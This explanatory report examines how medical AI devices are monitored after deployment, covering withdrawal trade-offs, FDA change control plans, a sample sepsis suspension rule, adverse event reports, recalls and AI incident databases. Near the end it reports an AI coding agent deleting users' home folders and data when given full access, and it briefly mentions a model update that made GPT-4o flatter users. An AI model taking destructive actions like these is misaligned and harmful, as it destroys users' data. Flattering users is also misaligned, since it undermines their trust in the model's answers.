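Giving data to a regulator does not make it public. Until 2019, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme kept many adverse events out of public view. This supports the patients' demand for open monitoring and the UK commission's plan for a public search tool.

Harvey expects monitoring to benefit patients and developers only if someone enforces and funds it. Jennifer Dixon heads the Health Foundation, the charity that supported the UK commission's research. She said in the government's press release that the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI.

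### When withdrawal does more harm than the fault

A regulator can hurt patients by leaving a bad model in use or by withdrawing a good one. The 100 hospitals from the earlier example all use the same stroke program and together see 3,000 patients a year with blocked arteries, or 250 a month. The rates of late diagnosis below are invented.

| Situation | Blockages found late | Patients per month |
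|---|---|---|
| Program working properly | 10% | 25 |
| Program with a mild fault | 16% | 40 |
| No program | 20% | 50 |
| Program with a severe fault | 32% | 80 |

A severely faulty program is worse than none here because doctors trust it and leave unflagged scans until later. Keeping it in use causes 30 more late diagnoses a month than switching it off. Withdrawing a program that works causes 25 more than keeping it. Suppose the regulator does not know which of the two it is dealing with, and either mistake would last equally long. If p is the probability of a severe fault, withdrawal is the better choice when

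30 × p > 25 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above about 45%.

The two mistakes may not last equally long. Suppose a severe fault would be found within two months anyway, so leaving the program in use causes 60 late diagnoses. If a withdrawn program takes six months to return, wrongly withdrawing it causes 150, and the regulator should be at least 71% sure of the fault before acting. If the program can return in two weeks, wrongly withdrawing it causes about 12, and the threshold falls to 17%. A regulator that can restore products quickly can therefore suspend them on much weaker evidence.

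Proof of a fault is not enough to justify withdrawing a program. With the mild fault, the program is clearly worse than it should be, but withdrawing it would add ten late diagnoses a month. The regulator should order a repair and leave the program running in the meantime.

The regulator will seldom know how patients would fare without the program, since hardly any cleared devices have studies of patient outcomes. Someone may report a patient harmed by a faulty program, but nobody files a device report about a stroke found late because the program was switched off. A regulator that learns mainly from such reports will underestimate the harm its own caution causes. Coleman and Pencina warn that bad regulation can keep lifesaving devices from patients, but they offer no figures. Hospitals could provide some by continuing to count late diagnoses after a program is withdrawn.

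### Deciding cases or auditing decisions

A regulator that decides each case examines the evidence about a model and orders its repair, suspension or recall. A regulator that audits leaves those choices to manufacturers and hospitals, tells them what to monitor and record, and inspects a sample of their decisions. The capacity objection is strong against deciding every case and fairly weak against auditing.

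An auditor might review a year of closed complaints about the stroke program and ask why the company treated each missed artery as an expected error while the miss rate doubled. Such an audit would change the company's behaviour only if it could be penalised for bad decisions as well as for missing forms.

The UK commission leans towards auditing. HTN describes a model of shared responsibility in which contracts between manufacturers and health care providers would set out who controls which risks. The commission hopes this will keep frontline staff from bearing all the responsibility once a product is in use. Fines would give the MHRA a way to penalise a manufacturer without ordering a recall.

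Hospitals can also audit models. Coleman and Pencina discuss a proposal, based on American rules for medical laboratories, under which accreditation bodies would approve local AI units that test models on their own hospitals' patients. They like that the units would be close to patients, but doubt that most hospitals could staff them and worry that other units would not learn of a fault that one unit found. Requiring units to share their findings would address the second problem but not the staff shortage.

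Audits usually come after the decision, and sometimes after the harm. A regulator therefore still needs the power to decide some cases itself, especially when a company refuses to act or when several companies' products have the same fault. It also needs a standard to audit against. If nobody decided beforehand how many missed strokes were too many, an inspector will struggle to show that the manufacturer waited too long.

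## The case for rules agreed before deployment

The argument for advance rules is that the manufacturer, hospital and regulator can settle most of the question while the model still works, by agreeing what to measure, what level calls for action and what the action is. This is harder once the model is faulty, when the manufacturer tends to be worried about the cost of a recall, the hospital may be short of nurses and the regulator often has little data.

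Such a rule would make it harder for a company to dismiss complaints about missed strokes one at a time as expected errors, because it would have to explain why it ignored an agreed limit on the miss rate. A doctor on the night shift could switch a model off without having to defend her judgement the next morning. The parties should also find it easier to agree on a rule before deployment, when nobody knows whose fault the next failure will be, although the manufacturer can probably guess better than its customers.

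Medical device law already has one kind of advance agreement, the predetermined change control plan. It mainly covers how a manufacturer may change a model, with much less on when someone is required to change it.

### What a change control plan contains

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which can include retraining. Since December 2022, American law has let it get permission in advance instead. The FDA reviews the plan as part of an application for the device, and the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

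- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It specifies whether every customer will get the same change or each site its own, and whether people or software will install it.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes pass marks fixed in advance and any triggers for retraining, such as observed drift or a certain amount of new data.
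- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

If a new version fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the result and keep the version out of use.

The FDA describes hypothetical software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the model's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, stays within a set margin of the original's. If a retrained version passes, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases it. If the new version instead turned out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer would need a new application to make that claim, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

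Comparing each update with the original version is important because small losses can add up. If a device catches 90% of cases and each update is allowed to lose up to two percentage points compared with the previous version, five updates could bring it down to 80%. Applying the same limit to the comparison with the original would keep it at 88% or above. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version.

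A plan can also cover new makes or software versions of a scanner, or improved performance in a group of patients for whom the device is already authorised. It cannot cover a new intended use, and most changes to the plan itself need a new application. The current text is FDA's August 2025 reissue. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, it keeps the three parts and gives no blanket permission for models to learn on their own or for manufacturers to replace them.

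At least one manufacturer has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The protocol also required the developers not to use any patient's data for both training and testing, and to check that no subgroup fared worse than before.

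### How many devices have one

Most AI devices have no predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right and covered the same products, only 15 of the 626 devices authorised in 2023 and 2025 would have had plans. That seems unlikely, so the researchers probably counted differently.

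Dabek's team calls the low number a missed opportunity and suspects unidentified barriers. Part of the explanation may be that many manufacturers sell locked models and may not intend to retrain them. A senior FDA official, Jessica Paulsen, also advised companies to use plans only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *PCCPs*.

### Plans in the UK and the EU

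MHRA, the UK's regulator, has agreed five guiding principles with its American and Canadian counterparts and published them as *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles are not a route to authorisation. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, has a similar status. It treats plans as optional and warns that some countries may not accept them.

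In the EU, Article 43(4) of the AI Act exempts a change from a new assessment if the provider defined and documented it during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. EU device law is separate, and *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) finds no equivalent of the American plan in any EU instrument. A manufacturer could therefore have advance permission to retrain a model in the United States and still need to negotiate the same change in the EU.

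### A sample rule for a sepsis model

A hospital and its supplier could write a rule for when to stop using a model, which a change control plan does not cover. The rule below is an untested illustration with invented levels, for a large hospital whose model normally raises an alert for 9% of patients a day and catches 60% of sepsis cases.

| Stage | Trigger | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
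| Warning | Over a week, the daily share of patients with an alert averages above 13% or below 5%; or the model caught fewer than 50 of the last 100 confirmed sepsis cases | Check the data feed and recent software updates, review 30 flagged patients, and tell the supplier within two working days | Head of clinical AI |
| Suspension | The weekly average exceeds 18%; or no alerts appear for 12 hours; or the model caught fewer than 40 of the last 100 cases | Hide the alerts within an hour, start manual checks of temperature and blood pressure, and tell the supplier the same day | Senior clinician on duty |
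| Repair | Any suspension | Explain the cause and propose a remedy within 10 working days | Supplier's head of product safety |
| Return to service | The model has run silently for at least two weeks and 100 new sepsis cases | Restore the alerts if the alert share is between 6% and 12% and the model caught at least 55 of the 100 cases | Chair of the clinical AI committee |

A real rule would name a person and a deputy for each job title. It would also cover a complete absence of alerts, because nurses may take that as a good sign. It would use both the alert share and confirmed cases, because the alert share is available immediately and confirmed cases arrive later.

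The 24-hospital study of Epic's model allows a rough check of the rule. The average share of patients with an alert was 15% two weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case and 21% a week later. On those figures, the rule would have triggered a warning and then a suspension at about the time Michigan's staff paused their alerts. The hospital would have had a week's notice but would not have suspended the alerts any sooner. This comparison also makes the rule look better than it should, because it is easy to choose good levels after the event.

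Those patients may also have been sicker, in which case the rule would have switched off an accurate model during an emergency. A sensible version of the rule would let the senior clinician keep the alerts on for another 48 hours, with written reasons, if a review of flagged patients suggested that most alerts were right. Article 26 of the AI Act would give European hospitals less freedom to do this.

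The test for returning a model to service can also give the wrong result. A fully repaired model that catches 60% of cases in the long run would fail the 55-case requirement by chance about one time in eight. A model that still caught only half of cases would pass nearly one time in five. Waiting for more cases would reduce both errors but keep a good model out of use for longer.

### Letting software apply the rule

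Software can apply rules like these without waiting for a committee. Researchers have tested several versions on stored data, but apparently not in live patient care.

AEGIS, the system that Afdideh and colleagues built, separately determines whether a newly retrained model is fit for release and whether the version in use is at risk. The separation is useful because a hospital may have a sound replacement ready for a failing model, or may have no safe version at all.

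The researchers tested AEGIS on a sepsis model, using records from a public competition, and created most of the failures themselves. In one round they corrupted a batch of 25,000 records. The retrained model's sensitivity fell to 43%, and AEGIS rejected it and raised an alarm about the released version as well. A separate test used a real difference between two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients or more, AEGIS flagged the second hospital's data every time and raised no false alarms on the first hospital's. AEGIS checks only for changes in the inputs, so it could miss concept drift.

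AEGIS's rules were also less transparent than they look. One candidate caught 70.2% of cases, down from 72.3% for the reference version, and AEGIS sent it to clinicians for review because of the decline. AEGIS then approved the next candidate, which caught only 69.7%, a decision that is hard to reconcile with the first.

Tzanis and Klontzas (2025), in *ReclAIm*, went further and let software start the retraining. Their system, which runs on a large language model, retrains an image-reading model when any performance measure falls by more than 5%. It did so for 8 of 18 models, and in the clearest cases performance returned almost to its earlier level. But for six of those eight, the "new" images were a random portion of the original collection, so there was no drift over time to correct. The system also needs the true diagnosis for every image it checks. Tzanis and Klontzas still want a person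 to approve updates.

A gentler option is to reduce what a system may do on its own. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose this in *ClinGuard* for AI agents that handle tasks such as arranging a patient's move to a nursing home. A circuit breaker would lower the agent's autonomy when monitoring showed a problem, so that staff had to approve more of its actions. They have run the framework on stored hospital records, but a pilot at Duke University is still only proposed.

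Automatic suspension seems better than automatic retraining. A person can reverse a mistaken suspension in minutes if the software alerts someone and the ward has a fallback. Retraining can build the triggering fault into the model, as the corrupted records in the AEGIS test show.

### Failures nobody foresaw

A rule can catch a problem nobody foresaw, as long as somebody thought to measure what the problem affects. A limit on the share of women called back would have caught the mammography program that tripled its call-backs, even if nobody had predicted the update to the X-ray equipment. Rotalinti and colleagues say that restoring acceptable performance in that case requires recalibrating the alert thresholds for the equipment's software version. A manufacturer could now write that change into a plan.

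A fault is much harder to catch when it affects something nobody is measuring, as OpenAI found when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The sample sepsis rule has similar gaps. If the model began to miss sepsis only in dialysis patients, the totals would barely change, because those patients might account for three or four of the 100 cases.

Defenders of advance rules can reply that the agreed limits should mark the point where staff must act, while leaving them free to act sooner. They are right, but that freedom is harder to maintain in practice, because a manager who knows the model is within its limits may be quicker to dismiss a nurse who has noticed a real problem.

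### Who sets the threshold

A supplier would want the sample rule's suspension level set at 30 cases out of 100 rather than 40, and a hospital that has built its routines around the model may agree. Both could argue for 30 honestly, because there is rarely a correct number. Afdideh and colleagues call all their thresholds illustrative and note that American and European rules do not specify the actual figures.

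In a change control plan, the manufacturer proposes the pass marks, but the FDA reviews them before anyone knows whether a particular update will pass. Private agreements lack this check. Outsiders can't always review the pass marks themselves. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of the performance requirements, but companies may withhold trade secrets, and Dabek's team found all four of the elements it looked for in only 72% of plans.

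The hospital should set the level that triggers suspension, because its patients bear the risk while a faulty model runs. The manufacturer can propose the tests a repair must pass, and a regulator can check them. Wu and colleagues add a useful limit by letting hospitals adjust thresholds only within declared ranges, with the software rejecting any setting outside them. If staff override the system too often, a new threshold runs in the background, and clinicians review the results before it takes effect.

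Someone still has to choose the ranges, but a regulator or professional body could do that once for many hospitals. That is far more practical than approving each hospital's number. The same body could also test each proposed rule on records of past failures and reject any rule that those failures would not have triggered.

### Permission to retrain is not a duty

A manufacturer with an authorised plan can choose not to retrain its model even after the model drifts past the retraining trigger. The FDA states in its 2024 guidance that choosing not to make a planned change does not count as a deviation from the plan. Making the change improperly generally does, and can expose the company to seizure of the product or a court injunction. Under the plan, a bad repair is therefore riskier for the company than no repair. The company must still report harm and correct dangerous products, but a slow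 decline in performance may not trigger those duties.

Plans still help, because a company without one may put off retraining to avoid a new application. The 2022 law also lets the FDA require notification if a device does not work as intended under its plan. The agency can set performance requirements too, but these apply to changes made under the plan, so it probably could not use them to make a company retrain.

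A purchase contract could give the supplier the missing duty to repair the model. It could let the hospital stop paying from the day it suspends the model, and end the contract if the supplier does not deliver a repair that passes an agreed test within 90 days. The supplier would then lose money by waiting. The contract would have to specify the test in detail, because a supplier required only to retrain the model could do so without fixing it.

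## What adverse event reports show about AI medical devices

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). These reports generally do not reveal a failing model early, so manufacturers and regulators cannot rely on them for that, and hospitals have more need to check their own models. The reports do cover broken machines, frozen software and some dangerous misunderstandings by users, but none of the main studies of AI device recalls attributes any recall to drift.

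### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues matched adverse event reports from 2010 to 2023 with the AI devices that the FDA cleared in the same years, which gave them 943 reports and 823 devices. By their count, fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. This figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product type, in which the four largest types account for 82% of the reports, but the reports are highly concentrated by either measure.

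Two products alone had 594 reports. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes in patients' samples had 319, mostly for naming the wrong microbe. DarioHealth's home glucose meter had 275, many of them caused by user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. The makers of these products may simply be more diligent about reporting than their rivals, so the counts don't show that either product is worse.

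Most AI medical devices have no adverse event reports. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, looked up 691 devices and found 489 reports about 36 of them. At least some of the other 655 have very likely had problems worth reporting.

The labels on the reports are a poor guide to how serious a problem was. Of the 943 reports, 91% are labelled "malfunction", 9% "injury" and two "death". In both death reports, a spouse told DarioHealth that a user of its meter had died, but nothing in the reports links the death to the meter. Two reports about WAVE, a remote patient-monitoring system, are labelled only "malfunction", although in both cases the system failed to send an emergency alert to the right person, which could kill someone if it happened again.

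Many reports also lack basic facts, and those about AI devices lack more of them than reports about devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The counts Babic and colleagues give for the second row work out to 65% rather than 73%, which is still well above the general figure. The missing locations matter most for drift, because an investigator needs to know whether ten complaints came from ten hospitals or from one. Manufacturers cannot always supply the missing information. In one report, DarioHealth wrote that the user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff.

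Adverse event reports often don't show whether the AI contributed to the problem. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) describes a review of 429 reports about AI devices. The AI may have contributed to the problem in 108 (25%), and another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell.

### Who raises the problem

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about machine-learning devices. Manufacturers filed 241 of these, hospitals and similar facilities filed 11, and the other 14 were voluntary.

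A manufacturer must report problems it learns about from anybody, so a patient's phone call can reach the FDA as the company's report, in the company's words. These figures therefore do not mean that manufacturers noticed most of the faults. Companies sometimes mention who complained, but there is no reliable count of who noticed first.

Babic and colleagues describe a report about a hospital patient who had a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a scan to assess blood flow to the heart. The result was wrong, but this came to light only because the patient later developed serious chest pain and had a second scan. HeartFlow investigated and blamed a mistake by one of its analysts rather than the software.

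Only 25 of the 266 reports mainly concerned errors by an algorithm. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184, largely because of mechanical problems such as moving arms, overheating or scans that stopped midway.

The way people used the device was the main problem in only 18 reports, but 10 of those involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about device faults. In five cases, a consumer heart monitor showed a normal rhythm while the user was having a heart attack. The monitor can detect some irregular rhythms but cannot detect heart attacks. One user put off seeking help because of the reading.

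One patient's report is enough to reveal this kind of danger. Retraining the model would not help, but a clearer warning might. The manufacturer could clarify the warning without waiting for statistics, although in these cases it attributed the events to user error.

### Why one patient is not enough

A wrong probability is much harder to recognise. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that puts every patient's chance of having a disease at 80% when only 30% of them have it, an error that no single case could reveal.

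If the model were right, about eight in ten of these patients would have the disease, and the chance of seeing three or fewer cases among ten patients would be less than one in a thousand. Anyone who saw those ten results together could therefore be nearly certain that something was wrong. A smaller error takes longer to detect. If the true rate were 70%, good evidence of a problem would require roughly 100 patients.

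The evidence may exist quite early, but it is spread across separate patients' records, and possibly none of the cases is reportable on its own. Somebody has to follow up all the patients, including those whose predictions seemed fine, because more diligent reporting of individual cases would not solve this problem.

### How long recalls take

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The median recall came 458 days after authorisation, and the middle half came between 263 and 1,092 days.

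The median of 458 days is counted from the FDA's authorisation of a device to its recall. It does not show how long it took to notice a fault, because the study does not record when each fault appeared. The median also covers only devices that companies had already recalled. Many of the 903 devices were new, so their later recalls are missing and the typical delay may prove longer.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 60 recalled devices out of 950 in November 2024. The extra three months and 47 devices are unlikely to explain the difference from Ren and colleagues' count, so the two teams probably matched devices to recalls differently. Lee and colleagues found 182 recalls, of which 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance. That is about double the share for all devices cleared through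 the 510(k) process, which suggests that many of the products were faulty from the start. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

Adverse event reports could not have prompted most of these recalls, and a regulator who relied on MAUDE would have had no warning about roughly two-thirds of the devices. Lin and colleagues found no report for 26 of 40 recalled devices, and Ren and colleagues found no MAUDE report for 29 of 43. Ren and colleagues also searched European safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrections, and found 22 of the 43 devices in neither source. The searches may have missed some reports because product names were inconsistent. The makers of the unreported devices presumably learned of the faults from their own tests or from complaints that they did not have to report.

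In Lin and colleagues' study, companies had recalled 39% of the devices with adverse event reports but only 4% of those without. The figures do not show whether the reports came before the recalls, and news of a recall can prompt users to report problems.

### No recall attributed to drift

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorts 162 recalls of AI devices by the root cause in the FDA's records and compares them with 43,100 recalls of other devices that came through the 510(k) process.

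| Root cause | AI devices | Other devices |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 7% |
| Still under investigation by the company | 23% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 14% |
| Changes to software, or poor control of them | 4% | 1% |
| Use error | 1% | 1% |
| Software in the use environment | 0 | 0.2% |

Drift is not one of the categories. "Software in the use environment" is perhaps the closest, and no AI recall came under it. Some of the 37 recalls still under investigation could be cases of drift, as could some of those blamed on software design. If a scanner update made a program miss strokes, the program's manufacturer might reasonably record the cause as a design that didn't allow for such updates. The recorded root cause comes mainly from the manufacturer's investigation, and the FDA checks whether its reasoning makes sense.

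Lin and colleagues describe why each of the 40 devices in their study was recalled. The reasons include noise that could damage a patient's hearing, lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, and software that could flip an image. The reason closest to drift is a program's low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment. The program may have deteriorated or may never have been sensitive enough. For devices recalled more than once, they give only examples of the reasons, and one device had 27 recalls.

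Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of the 182 recalls they studied to diagnostic or measurement errors, based on the causes that manufacturers gave. Drift would fit in that category, but so would a bad batch of test chemicals or a mistake in a formula.

These studies therefore attribute no recalls to drift, but the number it caused is unknown. Outsiders could seldom work it out. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, compiled the data that Ren and colleagues later used. They found sensitivity and specificity figures for only three of the 43 recalled devices. The other 40 had no published baseline from which to measure a decline.

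Manufacturers may also correct drift without a recall. Lee and colleagues counted software updates only if the company had labelled them as recalls. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 45% of the radiology AI devices in a 2026 analysis had received new software versions. Some of those updates may have corrected a decline in performance, but it is impossible to tell from a version number.

The recall studies do not identify who first raised each problem either. In the best-known cases of declining or suspect models, hospital staff and researchers did. Nurses at Michigan complained about the sepsis alerts, and Kolla and colleagues found the Veterans Health Administration's extra false positives by analysing five years of records.

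### Missing evidence and usage problems

Ren and colleagues also examined which kinds of devices were more likely to be recalled. In the raw figures, companies recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported study of clinical performance, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those whose public documents had no information on this.

The differences are less clear after adjustment for other features of the devices. Devices with missing information about a study had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a reported study, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range, so missing information might go with slightly fewer recalls or with more than three times as many.

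Usage problems, where people did not use a device as its manufacturer expected, had a stronger association with recall. Companies recalled devices with these problems at 3.33 times the rate of other devices, but the interval is wide (0.97 to 10.71) because only 12 recalled devices had a recorded usage problem. For one type of radiology device with a usage problem in a European notice and no clinical study, the estimated chance of recall within a year is 49%, with an interval (10% to 98%) too wide for a hospital to base a decision on.

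Ren and colleagues treat a factor as raising the risk if there is at least an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1. This lenient test is reasonable for choosing what to study next but is a weak basis for policy.

Even a precise ratio would not show that usage problems cause recalls. A popular device could have more usage problems and more recalls because more people can misuse it or find a fault in it. The European notices add another difficulty, because they often announce the same corrections that the FDA records as recalls. Ren and colleagues matched devices with problems reported at any time and did not trace what led to each recall, although they write in their summary that usage problems "most often triggered recalls".

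The same caution applies to clinical evidence. A company that pays for a good study may also write better software and test it more carefully, so requiring other companies to run studies might not reduce their recalls by much. Devices that combined software with hardware made up only about a quarter of all the devices but 29 of the 43 that were recalled. They had the clearest association with recall, at 4.45 times the rate for software alone (interval 1.92 to 10.66), though many of their recalls may have been unrelated to AI.

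Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This makes a real association more plausible, though the two studies cover many of the same devices. Research on other devices gives less reason to expect that recalls can be predicted. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes an analysis of high-risk treatment devices, more than a third of which had serious recalls. No consistent features distinguished the recalled devices from the others.

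### What the counts leave out

MAUDE does not record how often hospitals use each device, so readers cannot calculate a rate from the number of reports alone. Suppose that in one year hospitals run one stroke program on 500,000 scans and it has ten reports, while they run another on 20,000 scans and it has two. The second program has five times as many reports per scan, but the report counts in MAUDE would make the first look worse.

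The same gap makes it hard to tell whether adding AI has made a product more dangerous. Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations, in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. In about three years on the market without AI, the system had unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. More unconfirmed reports have followed since its maker added AI in 2021. An investigator would need the number of operations in each period to compare them fairly. It would also help to know whether surgeons became more willing to report problems once the product carried an AI label.

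Companies do not always report what they know. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study of medical devices in general. Its researchers concluded that incomplete, inaccurate and late information from some companies had led to an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. Stricter enforcement could get some of those events reported, but not missed diagnoses that nobody connected with a device.

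MAUDE also doesn't show when staff give up on a tool. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage program that doctors find useless and ignore. The doctors have no particular reason to complain to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has nothing to report. They compare this with crime statistics, which can count arrests but not undetected offences. Ignoring a bad tool may protect patients in that hospital, but it leaves no report that could alert others.

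Some researchers are more hopeful about what large numbers of reports can reveal. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Medical Device Recall* describes a program that used public data to predict recalls of all kinds of devices three, six and twelve months ahead. The clinicians who developed it had repeatedly reported safety problems with catheters. To their knowledge, the FDA had replied only with written acknowledgements, though manufacturers adopted some of the clinicians' suggestions. A program like this could help the FDA choose which reports to investigate first.

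The program would probably help less with AI devices, because most of them have no adverse event reports for it to analyse. It also learns from past recalls, so it would be good at finding the kinds of fault that companies already recall products for. If no past recall is labelled as drift, the program has no examples of drift to learn from.

### The move from MAUDE to AEMS

The FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which combines reports about drugs, devices, food and other products the agency regulates. The FDA launched AEMS in March 2026 and announced that it would replace MAUDE in May. On 7 May, Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026) still expected the change by the end of the month.

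People looking up device reports have probably been switched to AEMS, though the whole migration may not be complete. In a guide for manufacturers dated 4 June, Chen (2026) describes AEMS as the main public source of device reports. In July, however, the FDA still said it was "implementing" the system across its products, including devices.

AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Outside researchers could see reports up to three months sooner, but the change doesn't shorten the time before somebody suspects the device and files a report. Reed Smith adds that the FDA acknowledges significant limitations in the data.

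Nothing suggests that the new system adds fields for AI devices, such as the model's version, its alert threshold or the probability it gave the patient. The FDA mentions AI only as a tool for digitising reports and removing confidential details. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, describes coding changes for device reports that involve dropping some country and event codes.

The codes for device problems do not help much either. None of the most common codes that openFDA, the FDA's open data service, lists for reports from April to August 2026 mentions AI or drift. "Computer Software Problem" appears 11,850 times, and a code meaning that no suitable term was available appears 15,295 times. A hospital that suspected its stroke program had drifted would probably choose the code for incorrect or imprecise results, which appeared in about 157,000 reports in those five months.

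## What AI incident databases record and what follows from a report

No regulator equivalent to the FDA oversees chatbots, hiring programs or coding assistants. Their failures can be recorded in a public database, but an entry does not oblige anyone to repair anything. The two best-known databases consist mainly of news stories, and neither describes a routine step for telling the developer about a new entry. When a repair follows, the cause is usually bad publicity, a lawsuit or a regulator, any of which could have had the same effect without the database.

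### How a news story becomes an entry

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, maintains the AI Incident Database. Anyone can use a web form to submit a source, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing or a social media post. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions. Only 123 named contributors made 4,932 of those submissions, and most contributors sent in articles they happened to read.

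Editors then decide whether the source describes a new incident or adds to an old one. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them to look for a specific event that harmed someone, or nearly did, and that probably would have gone differently without the AI. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, that counts as a near harm. It usually doesn't count if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked. The editors record what the sources allege, in cautious wording, and do not investigate what happened.

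Because an incident must involve a specific event, the database is a poor place to look for drift. When a source offers only a statistical pattern, editors are supposed to file it as an "issue", a category for harms that haven't happened yet or that nobody has detected yet. If someone submitted the Veterans Health Administration's 18,300 extra false positives, editors would probably file them as an issue.

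The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The public cannot submit reports to it yet, though the OECD is developing a way to do so. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it works:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
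2. A small language model discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common answer decides the label.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles.

The OECD does not independently verify the stories in its monitor. It also adds articles to an entry for only four days, so a later story about the cause of a failure may become a separate incident. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

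On its page *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, the AI Incident Database invites companies to explain what happened, why, and what they will do about it. Companies can ignore the invitation, and the editors' guide includes no step for sending it to them.

### Two entries and their consequences

In July 2026 two programmers complained publicly that GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that can run commands on a user's computer, had deleted their data. OpenAI already knew that the model was slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected data alone, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the story as *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, dated 12 July.

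OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux had said by 16 July that, in most of the cases, the user had given the model full access to the computer without the usual protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to change the home folder setting to a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. OpenAI said it was changing its documentation, steering users towards safer permissions and adding safeguards, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

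OpenAI responded within days, but the public complaints are enough to explain that, and nothing suggests that the OECD entry made a difference. The entry attributes the deletions to the model misinterpreting instructions and permissions, which would not have helped an engineer find the fault. It also has no field for OpenAI's response or for whether the new safeguards work.

The AI Incident Database has an entry on Epic's sepsis model, Incident 123, based on coverage of the 2021 study from Michigan. One of its stored articles, Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021), includes Epic's reply. The company said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said Michigan's alert threshold was rather low, and better suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients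 than to ordinary ward staff. Epic later released a new version, but nothing connects the release to the database, and any influence the entry had would be hard to separate from the study's.

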